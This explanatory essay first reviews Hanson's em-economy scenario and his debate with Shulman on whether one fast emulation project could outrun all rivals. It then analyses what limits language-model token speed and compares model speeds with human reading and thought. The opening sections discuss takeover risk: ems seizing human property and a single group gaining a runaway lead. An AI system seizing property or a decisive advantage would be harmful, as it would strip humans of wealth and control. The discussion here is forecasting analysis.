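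Hanson expects an em to fit a subjective career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that its early training stays useful. He also expects the whole em era to last only a year or two in human time, but a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years. That is long enough for religions, fashions and political systems to come and go, even if technology changes slowly by the ems' standards.

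Caplan thinks this should worry ordinary humans, who in Hanson's scenario live off their investments in the em economy. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would reach about 40% per calendar year. That figure requires around 100 generations a year. At 1,000x, a year holds only 40 generations of 25 years each, so the risk is 18%, which is still high for an annual risk. Hanson replies that he offered humans a reasonable hope of keeping their wealth, with no guarantee, and that he can say little about what follows the em era.

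Slower growth would also weaken one of Hanson's reasons for expecting speeds near 1,000x, which was that slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. If the economy doubled once a year, ems at 83x would already experience 83 years per doubling.

### Fast managers, speed classes and crowded cities

Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, so the extra speed has to be worth the money. Hanson thinks it is most worthwhile in jobs that involve coordinating many things at once, such as management and the design of large software systems.

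One of his examples is a firm with 256 workers in teams of four, each team reporting to one of 64 line managers. A conventional hierarchy would put 16 managers above those, then four, then one chief executive. A single boss running 21 times faster than the workers could do the jobs of all 21 senior managers for about the same computing cost, without the meetings they would need with each other. In every hour of the workers' time, the boss could give each line manager about 20 minutes, as the boss experiences them. The line manager would move temporarily to faster hardware for the meeting.

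One objection is that the whole firm could run fast. Sixteen workers, four line managers and one boss, all at 16x, would do about as much work per hour as the larger firm. They would need less memory, but this saves little because, as Grace explains, memory dominates an em's cost only at extremely low speeds. Having far fewer colleagues to keep informed seems a much bigger advantage.

Hanson replied that faster ems have to live closer together. At 1,000x, two ems can talk without noticeable delay when they are up to 15 kilometres apart. If the small team ran 16 times faster, that distance would shrink to about 940 metres, and the team would need expensive space near everyone it dealt with. Critics answered that fast ems would still have plenty of neighbours to talk to and could slow down for an occasional distant call. Hanson responded that a task usually requires particular people, and that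 most tasks are needed at a set time, with little reward for finishing much sooner.

This reply works better for a negotiator than for a team that can work alone for subjective years. Hanson's chapter summaries for *The Age of Em* allow for such teams, suggesting that very fast individuals or small groups might spend their subjective lifetimes building a single software system. They also place many of the very fastest ems on the outskirts of cities, even though city centres generally house faster ems than the suburbs.

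Faster ems would also have higher status. They would tend to be richer, hold the important posts and have more time to prepare for an argument. Because speeds would cluster around a few standard values, these advantages would create a visible class system. Rulers could run faster than their subjects, which Hanson thinks would make strong central government more practical. He considers one vote per em unworkable because ems could be copied so easily, and suggests weighting votes by speed instead, although that would require intrusive monitoring.

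For jobs that need a body, Hanson still expects minds running at 1,000 times human speed to have bodies a millimetre or two tall, so small that gravity would seem weak and winds strong. *Economics Of The Singularity* describes a scenario in which many billions of workers with such bodies fit in the volume of one skyscraper and pay rents that few humans could afford.

Most em work would take place in virtual reality, which would let cities grow larger. Doubling a city's population now raises output per person by about 10%, but raises the cost of traffic congestion per person by 34%. Ems could meet colleagues across town without moving their brains, so they could have the benefits of size with much less congestion. Hanson concludes that most ems might live in a few enormous cities, or even in one.

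Goods would still have to travel, and a one-hour delivery across town would feel like six weeks to a 1,000x em, so firms would make things as close as possible to where people used them. Spaceflight would be even less attractive.

### Could one fast group outrun everyone else?

All of this assumes that many firms and "clans" (each made up of all the copies of one original person) compete with each other. Shulman's forecast instead depends on one group getting so far ahead that nobody can compete with it.

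Hanson had opened that part of the 2008 debate with a post called *Emulations Go Foom*, "foom" being Yudkowsky's word for a very rapid takeoff. He imagined dozens of groups trying to build the first em once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He found it hard to see how the winner could be much more than a year ahead. Secrets would leak, and the first group to make an em might not be the first to make one cheaply. The leader might earn trillions, but Hanson expected the whole economy to settle into a new, faster rate of growth.

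Shulman replied the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. His main point was that the first group with a cheap em could put copies of its own engineers to work on making ems cheaper still. He described the feedback with three quantities: the project's accumulated research *s*, its computing hardware *h*, and its efficiency *e*, the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

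d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

and *e* itself rises as research accumulates. If, say, efficiency rises in proportion to *s*, research doubles at a steady pace, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling ten times shorter. If efficiency rises only with the square root of *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last. Shulman expected that a large enough stock of hardware would overcome diminishing returns and set off an explosion.

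A government could supply that hardware by handing over much of the country's server capacity. Shulman thought this would run many millions of copies at human speed, whereas a few thousand human researchers had previously been enough to make good progress. If the hardware needed rises in proportion to speed, servers that could run ten million copies at human speed could instead run 10,000 at 1,000 times that speed. A private firm might raise the money for the hardware by secretly selling music, games and books made by its ems.

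Hanson accused him of "a basic economic confusion", arguing that using your own ems for research costs you the rent that other people would have paid for them. Profits from ems also don't make a firm better at finding the next improvement, and its rivals can invest in research too. Miller, an economist who took part in the debate, added that a rival with a promising design could borrow whatever it needed.

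Shulman answered that he understood opportunity cost, but that only the leader could turn money into cheap expert labour. Renting out its ems would risk giving the design away and losing that advantage. He also doubted that lenders could rely on contracts and property rights during such an upheaval, or that a government that understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about how loyal copies would be. In Shulman's scenario, the project scans a few carefully chosen people, tests their copies thoroughly and regularly restores them from saved versions before their aims can drift. Hanson thought that copies would quarrel, as twins and political factions do, and doubted that they could hold a strong cartel together. In *The Age of Em*, he later moved some way towards Shulman's view. The ems he describes trust their clans more than people trust their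 identical twins, and clans act as units in finance and politics. But he still expects about 1,000 leading clans to compete for most of the work.

Hanson's economic reply is strong where the leader needs factories, customers and suppliers, because the leader has to buy from the same slow world as everyone else. It is weaker for research on em software, where experiments run on computers and results can be used immediately. *Researcher returns diminish* concedes that research free of physical limits could speed up somewhat, but notes that a million researchers at a million times human speed would use as much hardware as a trillion ems at human speed. The em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. Shulman's million copies at 1,000x would need as much hardware as a billion ems at human speed.

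The danger of a lead also depends heavily on when it occurs. Miller suggested that the first em might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. At that speed, a year's head start gives each copy about five weeks of thought, compared with 1,000 years at 1,000x. The one-year lead that Hanson was willing to grant would therefore be far more dangerous if it still held once ems had become cheap and fast.

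## What limits how quickly a language model can produce its next token?

A language model normally has to finish one forward pass for every token it writes, so its serial speed depends on how long a pass takes. Chips spend much of a pass fetching the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and some of it waiting for each other's results, so arithmetic is rarely the main limit.

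### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

Prefill is fast because the whole input is available from the start, so the chip can load a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of input tokens before fetching the next. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe this phase as compute-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units are kept busy and limit its speed.

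Decoding, by contrast, handles only one new token per pass, because each token depends on the ones before it. After "The witness was", for example, the model might pick "lying" or "asleep", and everything that follows depends on that choice. The chip has to load the weights again for each pass. Patel and Singh call this phase memory-bound, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle while data arrives.

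The system keeps some intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. The chip also has to read this cache at every step, so a longer text slows the model down.

### What happens in one step

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion weights arranged in 80 layers. It produces a token roughly as follows:

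1. The latest token enters the first layer as a list of several thousand numbers.
2. The layer combines this list with the stored context, which lets earlier words influence the next one. It then transforms the result further. Nearly all of this consists of multiplying the list by large tables of weights, which the chip reads from memory as it goes.
3. If several chips share the model, each holds only a slice of every table and gets only part of the answer. The chips add up their partial results and give everyone the total, an operation called an all-reduce. The next layer can't start before they finish.
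4. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. That token becomes the input for the next step.

Decoding is therefore serial in two ways: the tokens come one after another, and within each token the layers do too.

### The memory ceiling

A simple upper limit on speed follows from the reading alone:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

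At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. Patel and Singh calculate that a context of about 4,000 tokens adds 1.3 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens adds 42.9. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it would need 42 milliseconds per token to read the weights and the shorter context, which limits it to 24 tokens per second. At 4 bits per weight, the weights shrink to 35 gigabytes and the limit rises to 92 tokens per second.

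The 16-bit case is slightly artificial, since the model would not fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A chip with the newer HBM4 memory could hold the whole model. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, assumes that such a chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 18,000 gigabytes per second.

| Precision of weights | Context | Read per token | Limit on an H100 | Limit on an HBM4 chip |
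|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,000 tokens | 141 GB | 24 tokens/s | 127 tokens/s |
| 16-bit | 128,000 tokens | 183 GB | 18 tokens/s | 98 tokens/s |
| 4-bit | 4,000 tokens | 36 GB | 92 tokens/s | 496 tokens/s |
| 4-bit | 128,000 tokens | 78 GB | 43 tokens/s | 231 tokens/s |

The arithmetic limit is far higher than the memory limit. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, the H100's predecessor, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the memory limit at about 145 tokens per second and the arithmetic limit on the order of 10,000. Providers use the spare arithmetic capacity by serving many users in one batch, so the chip reads the weights once to produce the next token for all of them. It still has to read each user's stored context separately, because each one is different.

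Many recent models also read fewer weights per token by dividing most of their weights into "experts" and using only a few for each token. The reduction is greatest when the model serves one user at a time. With 8 of 256 experts active per token, a batch of 64 users needs about 87% of the experts, according to a formula in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026).

Chips can fall well short of the memory ceiling. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, with a single user. On one model, the L4 reached 81% of its ceiling, while the H100, which has 11 times the memory bandwidth, reached 27%.

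Chen attributes the gap to the time it takes to launch the hundreds of small programs, or kernels, that make up a pass. Chen tested this by recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it as a unit, which made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster. This supports the explanation, but the H100 still ran at about a third of its ceiling, so launch time can't account for most of the gap. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) reports an effect of similar size on an H100, where 280 to 448 launches per token make a step take 1.06 to 1.45 times as long as one fused program would.

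Lower precision doesn't always speed up decoding as much as it should in theory, either. On the L4, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights should have made decoding nearly four times faster. It was 3.6 times faster with the best software Chen tried, but only 1.4 and 1.05 times faster with two other common packages.

### Waiting for other chips

One way round the memory ceiling is to spread the weights over more chips. Eight H100s can read eight slices at once, which raises the 16-bit limit for the 70-billion-parameter model from 24 tokens per second to about 190. But they now have to exchange results in every layer, and this sets a second limit:

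time per token ≥ layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange

Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) measured 2.5 microseconds for a very small all-reduce between H100s in *flash-comm*. In a model with 80 layers and two all-reduces per layer, these delays add up to 0.4 milliseconds per token. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model could produce at most 2,500 tokens per second.

Newer chips don't necessarily help. The same exchange took 3.3 microseconds on Nvidia's later B300. Much of the delay comes from checking that every chip has its data ready. On the B300, this check alone took longer than a complete small exchange. Wang and colleagues wrote software that sends the ready signal along with the data, which shortened all-reduces on eight B300s by a median of 29%. But tokens arrived only 1.7 to 6.8% sooner, because all-reduces took up 11% of the time in the workload they profiled.

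In other systems, the exchanges take up most of the time per token. Liu analyzes a 671-billion-parameter model running on 16 Nvidia H20 chips, an export version with less computing power. Reading the weights takes about 0.6 milliseconds per token, but the 122 all-reduces take 4.0 milliseconds at 33 microseconds each, which limits a single user to about 205 tokens per second. The delay was about the same within a server as between servers, so Liu attributes it to the overhead of starting each exchange. If each exchange took the 2.5 microseconds that Wang and colleagues measured, all 122 would take 0.3 milliseconds.

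### From 0.7 to 20 milliseconds per pass

Two earlier estimates of the time for a forward pass differ by a factor of nearly 30. A 2022 calculation for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, gives about 0.7 milliseconds, based on 160 consecutive multiplications (two for each of 80 layers) at 4 to 5 microseconds each. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives 20 milliseconds, based on 200 multiplications at 100 microseconds each. The first estimate would allow about 1,400 tokens per second and the second 50.

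Both estimates are for A100s, and both assume that the chips do useful arithmetic much of the time. The target in the 2022 calculation is at least 40% of each chip's peak speed, and its figure of 4 to 5 microseconds is based on 30% to 50%. The estimate in Erdil's post requires close to the peak speed listed on the datasheet.

The main difference is how many chips share the work. In the 2022 calculation, 512 to 2,048 chips each take a small block of every multiplication, and they process hundreds of tokens from different users at once. At full speed, each block would take about a microsecond. Erdil instead starts from measurements of a single A100, on which a multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes at least 100 microseconds and even the smallest takes about 4.5. The 2022 figure is therefore about as long as the shortest possible multiplication, which would leave the chip mostly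 idle.

The 2022 calculation also uses a network connection of 2,000 gigabytes per second for each eight-chip server, about five times the roughly 400 of a standard H100 server. Using 400 in the same formula raises the time for each multiplication from 1.2 microseconds to about 21, and the time for the whole pass to more than 3 milliseconds.

Erdil's post is too pessimistic about the speeds providers can offer, because providers can split a model across chips and accept poor utilisation. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that the fastest possible pass of Llama 3 70B on H100s takes about 4.3 milliseconds, which is between the two earlier estimates.

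A language model produces tokens far more slowly than its chip's clock runs. An A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second, but reading from its fastest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. The shortest multiplication takes over 6,000 cycles. A token takes 28 million cycles on Erdil's estimate and about a million on the 2022 estimate. Counting each cycle, rather than each token, as a step of thought would therefore overstate a model's speed by a factor of roughly a million or more.

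### Buying speed with idle chips

According to the 2022 calculation, a provider can also make the model run *k*² times faster if it accepts a *k*-fold drop in utilisation.

The reason is that a matrix multiplication has three dimensions, whereas the data it uses has only two. Suppose a chip multiplies a block of *m* × *m* weights by data for *m* tokens. It does an amount of arithmetic proportional to *m*³ but moves an amount of data proportional to only *m*². Start with the smallest block that keeps the chip fully busy, so that arithmetic and data movement take equally long. Then make *m* smaller by a factor of *k*:

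- The arithmetic takes 1/*k*³ as long.
- Moving the data takes 1/*k*² as long, and this now sets the pace.
- The chip does arithmetic for (1/*k*³) ÷ (1/*k*²) = 1/*k* of the time.

With *k* = 2, the provider uses eight times as many chips and produces each token four times as fast, so each token uses twice as much chip time. With *k* = 10, a pass that takes 0.7 milliseconds would take 7 microseconds.

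Fixed delays rule out anything like that. The 2022 calculation itself allows about 1.5 microseconds of latency per multiplication, and 160 of those add up to 240 microseconds however small the blocks are. Erdil's paper asks why providers don't accept the trade more often, and finds that the delays get worse as the group of chips grows. If each exchange passes around a ring of chips, a larger ring means more hops. In a simplified version of his model, the time per token is

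layers × exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + weights in bytes ÷ (*N* × bandwidth)

where *N* is the number of chips. The second term shrinks as *N* grows, but the first one rises. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, with Erdil's assumption of four exchanges per layer, the formula gives:

| H100s | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | none | 24 |
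| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

Speed peaks at 26 chips and falls as more are added. The last rows exaggerate the decline, because a large group of chips would use a faster arrangement than a ring. Erdil's more detailed calculation adds the time it takes to start each operation, and gives 152 tokens per second for an 8-bit version of the same language model.

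Under this formula, halving the delay per hop cuts the time per token by nearly 40% at the best number of chips, while doubling memory bandwidth cuts it by only about 20%. A deep model is slower than a wide one with the same number of weights, because depth adds exchanges.

### How fast could the hardware get?

Davies and colleagues estimate how quickly the best possible hardware could generate tokens. Their model, LIMINAL, takes the time for arithmetic or memory reading, whichever is longer, and adds the time chips spend waiting for each other. It leaves out software overhead and assumes that data arrives from memory without stalls, so its results are upper limits on speed.

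LIMINAL estimates that 128 chips of roughly the current type can generate about 2,100 tokens per second for a single user on Llama 3 70B with a short context. The estimate is 776 for Llama 3.1 405B and 661 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. With stacked memory, on-chip memory or wafer-sized chips, the range rises to 1,500 to 2,800, even with a context of 128,000 tokens. Overall, LIMINAL concludes that current and near-term hardware can sustain 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second on leading models.

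Those limits depend heavily on how quickly the chips exchange data. The study assumes that each exchange among a large group of chips takes 1.5 microseconds and that each layer needs three. Even at that speed, exchanges add 0.36 milliseconds of waiting per token for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.14 milliseconds for reading the weights at 8 bits each. With Liu's figure of 33 microseconds per exchange, the same 128 chips would produce about 125 tokens per second instead of 2,100.

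Davies and colleagues say that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require changes to the algorithms, such as smaller models, shorter contexts or generating more tokens in parallel. At that speed, a model with 80 layers would have 1.25 microseconds per layer. A single exchange of data between chips takes longer than that in the large groups they consider, so faster memory wouldn't make that speed possible.

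Running faster for each user also reduces the total number of tokens the chips produce. The 128 chips that give one user 2,100 tokens per second could serve nearly 20,000 users at 42 tokens per second each, or 822,000 tokens per second in total. Most of the loss in efficiency occurs near the top speed. Lowering the speed per user from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt, because adding a few more users hardly slows the first one down.

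### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity to get more than one token out of each pass. A small, fast "drafter" writes several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own, and the drafter continues from there. Under the rule Erdil describes, if the large model gives a token probability *p* and the drafter gave it *q*, the large model accepts it with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. Combined with a matching rule for choosing the replacement, this gives every possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model were writing alone.

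The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the drafter's tokens. If it accepts each token with a probability of 80%, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass by Erdil's formula. Longer drafts soon stop helping because one wrong token invalidates everything after it. At 80% acceptance, even an endless draft would average only five tokens per pass. *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026) reports a method whose acceptance rate fell to 6.3% with drafts of 16 tokens, which reduced it to 0.36 times ordinary speed.

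For *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026), Zhou, Nie and colleagues retrained six kinds of drafter on the same data. Their best method made an 8-billion-parameter model about 3.2 times faster for a single user. With that method, the model wrote 613 tokens per second on the more predictable half of their tests and 351 on the other half. The least predictable of the ten tests was SWE-Bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, so agents may gain less than the average suggests.

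The technique is less efficient because the chip does arithmetic for guesses that it then throws away. This matters little when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but a busy server could use them for other users' requests. In the same study, the speed-up on a full server handling 64 simultaneous requests fell to between 1.4 and 1.5 times with short drafts, and to about nothing with longer ones. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) also finds that the technique can be slower than ordinary decoding under heavy use.

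### Moving the weights closer to the arithmetic

Another approach is to keep the weights in SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chip itself. Groq's chips read SRAM at up to 80,000 gigabytes per second, about 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its main memory. But Erdil found that Groq was only two to three times faster than the fastest provider using Nvidia chips. His formula predicts about this much, because speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth once delays matter.

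On-chip memory also holds very little. A Groq chip has about 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight would need around 300 chips just to hold its weights. Wafer-scale chips, each made from a whole disc of silicon, ease this problem and make exchanges quicker. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay, cites 1,500 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on hardware from Cerebras, which makes such chips. These designs are less flexible, however. Davies and colleagues estimate that they are nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary chips when users accept a modest speed, and that long contexts may not fit at all.

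The essay proposes going further and building the weights into the circuit, so that the chip never has to load them, but it offers no measurements. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* had suggested something similar, with a separate multiplier for each of 175 billion weights. The commenter estimated that this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. A fixed weight needs a much simpler circuit than a general multiplier, so building in the weights should take far less. But the owner could never update the model and would need new chips to replace it, which is a serious drawback when better models appear every few months.

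### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion models don't have to generate tokens one after another. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block about 12 times until it makes sense, which works out to around 20 finished tokens per pass. Each pass takes about three times as long as an ordinary model's because it uses more arithmetic and more of the model's experts, but the model is still much faster than one that generates a single token per pass.

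DeepMind made DiffusionGemma from an ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B, so the two are easy to compare. The figures below are for one user on one H100, and Gemma 4 already has the help of a drafter:

| | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 303 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 77.1 |
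| Tau2 Retail (customer-service agent) | 71.5 | 85.5 |

DiffusionGemma also writes shorter answers, about 4,000 tokens on average compared with 7,200. Dividing length by speed gives under 3 seconds per answer instead of 24. The answers are clearly worse, partly because the model chooses each token in a pass without taking into account its choices for the others. If a sentence could end with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", it might write "New Angeles" and have to fix it in a later pass. *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that using fewer passes makes these models faster but worse.

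The loss may be avoidable. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model produces six times as many tokens per pass as the ordinary Qwen3-8B and runs four times faster on a newer Nvidia chip, with comparable or better accuracy. The DeepMind team measured an average of only 1.8 tokens per pass from the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model in pure diffusion mode. The Nemotron models can also draft and check their own text, so the two results may come from different modes.

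Like speculative decoding, diffusion gains speed by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so its advantage disappears on a busy server. Once about 32 people used the same H100, ordinary Gemma 4 produced more text in total than the diffusion model. A diffusion model can draft tokens for an ordinary one, but the gains from the two techniques don't simply multiply, because both use the same spare capacity.

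### Using a smaller model

The simplest way to generate tokens faster is to use a smaller model. Developers often make one by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size, since larger models have more layers as well as more weights. Starting from 400 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule predicts 135 for one with 70 billion, and the fastest provider on Nvidia chips reached about 150 in 2024. Results from Zhou and colleagues also fit the rule, since halving the model from 8 to 4 billion parameters made it 1.3 to 1.4 times faster on the more predictable tests.

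Smaller models generally hold less knowledge and make more mistakes, so their extra speed is only useful if they can still do the task. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* speculates that combining a heavily distilled model with a much larger vocabulary, custom circuits and extreme cooling might eventually cut the time for a programming task from the 1.5 seconds it took on Cerebras hardware to 10 milliseconds. Most of that 150-fold gain would come from doing less computation per program, because the model would write the whole program in a handful of tokens.

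## How do current models' speeds compare with human reading, thinking and reaction?

Davies and colleagues estimated that current and near-term hardware could give a single user 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second on leading models. Most people get far less, because providers share each chip among many users. In November 2026, some of the most capable models wrote about 45 to 70 tokens per second, which by the usual estimates is several times faster than a person thinks in words. The same models take in text thousands of times faster than a person reads, but they often need longer than a person to begin a reply.

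### How fast the leading models write

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Their immediate predecessors are the best guide to their speed. Artificial Analysis' profile of the older OpenAI model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 45 to 49 tokens per second on 23 November 2026, depending on the reasoning effort the user chose. Its profile of the older Anthropic model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, reported 55 to 69 on 1 November. Artificial Analysis changed its method on 3 November to include the wait before the first token, which may explain some of the difference.

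Google's models have tended to write faster. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 108.6 tokens per second for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That is weak evidence about Gemini 4's speed, because the later model may differ in size and in how Google serves it.

| Model | Tokens per second | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | 23 November 2026 |
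| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 | 1 November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 109 | 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 7 June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 7 June 2026 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 7 June 2026 |

The June figures come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which ranks 87 models using Artificial Analysis data. Such readings change over time. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* puts Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and faster Google model, at 204 tokens per second instead of 222.

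Inception's Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, so it writes many tokens in each pass. Ordinary models can reach similar speeds on specialised chips. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama runs at 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. In 2026, one public demonstration ran a model at more than 10,000 tokens per second. None of these models is among the most capable, so users who want the best answers have to accept speeds below 100 tokens per second or pay for a faster mode.

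### What a faster mode costs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A fast mode runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice those prices. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens per second and that its fast mode gives roughly the same speed-up.

If Fable 5.2 writes at its predecessor's typical 62 tokens per second, its fast mode would reach about 155. An hour of continuous writing would cost about $9 at the standard speed and $45 in fast mode, or five times as much for 2.5 times the text.

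Hanson expected a year of an em's thought to cost the same at 1,000x human speed as at 10x. Fast mode doubles the price of the same amount of thought for a much smaller speed-up. Prices include profit and reflect demand, so they are only a rough guide to what the extra speed costs Anthropic. Still, a customer can't make a leading model a thousand times faster by renting proportionally more hardware.

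### How fast do people think in words?

To turn tokens per second into a speed-up factor, one needs a human rate to divide by. The 2023 forecast that called future models "sped-up workers" used 380 words per minute for human thinking. It also assumed 1.33 tokens per English word, which gives

380 words per minute × 1.33 tokens per word ÷ 60 = 8.4 tokens per second

A model that writes 100 tokens per second is about 12 times faster than human thought. GPT-6 Astra, which writes about 47 tokens per second, is 5.6 times faster, and Fable 5.1 is 7.4 times faster. A model would need to write about 8,400 tokens per second to be 1,000 times faster.

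A fast typist types about 60 words per minute, ordinary speech runs at around 150, and an average adult silently reads English non-fiction at about 238. Thought might be much faster than 380 words per minute, because people don't always think in complete sentences. Someone planning a trip may think "passport" and mean "I should check whether my passport is still valid before I book". If each word of inner speech stood for ten spoken ones, the equivalent rate would be 3,800 words per minute.

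| Human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Fable 5.1 (62 tokens/s) | A model at 100 tokens/s | Mercury 2 (1,075 tokens/s) | Needed for 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 60 | 1.3 | 47x | 75x | 808x | 1,330 tokens/s |
| Speech | 150 | 3.3 | 19x | 30x | 323x | 3,300 tokens/s |
| Silent reading | 238 | 5.3 | 12x | 19x | 204x | 5,300 tokens/s |
| Thinking in words | 380 | 8.4 | 7x | 12x | 128x | 8,400 tokens/s |
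| Abbreviated thought (invented) | 3,800 | 84 | 0.7x | 1.2x | 13x | 84,000 tokens/s |

The same model can be 47 times faster than a person or slightly slower, depending on the comparison. Typing speed is the right comparison for copying an existing text. Someone writing an original report spends much of the time deciding what to write, so they would average far fewer than 60 words per minute.

The rate of 380 words per minute seems the most useful of these for comparing reasoning, because current models also write out much of their reasoning in words. But both people and models do some of their thinking without words. A person can recognise a face or see that a chess position is lost without inner speech, and a model does a great deal of computation between tokens. The ratio therefore compares only the thinking done in words, and the amount done without words may be very different for the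 two.

The assumed ratio of 1.33 tokens per word adds a smaller error, since it holds only for some models and for ordinary English prose. For a model that needs 1.6 tokens per word, 100 tokens per second would be 9.9 times the speed of human thought instead of 12.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology measured the speed of human thought in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. ZME Science reports that they reviewed about a century of data on reaction times, typing, computer games and memory contests, and calculated how fast people process information in each. They arrived at about 10 bits per second, although the eyes alone take in around a billion.

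*Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by the leader of a team at the robot maker 1X, converts this rate of 10 bits per second into one token per second. It assumes a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, since choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits. By that standard, a model writing 100 tokens per second is 100 times faster than a person.

Real text carries less information than this because a reader can partly guess what comes next. A common estimate for English is about one bit per character, so a token of four or five characters carries about 4.5 bits. At that rate, a person's 10 bits per second equal 2.2 tokens per second, and the model's advantage drops to 45x.

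ZME Science's own figures don't support its claim that AI models are "millions of times faster than human cognition". It puts the models at kilobits to megabits per second, which is 100 to 100,000 times the human rate. A single stream of 100 tokens per second carries about 450 bits per second, which is below the low end of that range.

Bits also measure only the choice a person or model makes, not the work that went into it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A language model that reasons for three minutes and then answers "yes" has produced even fewer. The figure of 10 bits per second is a reasonable guide to how quickly people act on what they perceive, but a poor guide to how long a difficult proof takes.

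### Reading thousands of times faster

A model reads its input in parallel, so it reads much faster than it writes. A person reading 238 words per minute takes in about 5.3 tokens per second. A model that reads 10,000 tokens per second is about 1,900 times faster, and current models comfortably exceed that speed on long inputs.

Epoch AI, a research group, sent several models passages from Project Gutenberg books, mostly between 50,000 and 900,000 tokens long, and timed how long each model took to begin its reply with reasoning switched off. The researchers put a new random number near the start of each prompt so that the provider could reuse work from an earlier request only for the prompt's short opening. The table uses the curves they fitted to the results.

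| Reader | 100,000 tokens | 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 238 words per minute | 5.3 hours | 45 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 seconds (5,200x) | 27 seconds (5,900x) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 seconds (5,000x) | 20 seconds (8,000x) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 seconds (10,600x) | 11 seconds (14,000x) |

These times include sending the request, waiting in the provider's queue and producing the first token of the reply. Measuring only the time added by extra text removes most of that overhead. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt took an extra 0.07 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the model. A person would need 32 minutes to read the added text, so the models read it roughly 9,000 to 27,000 times faster.

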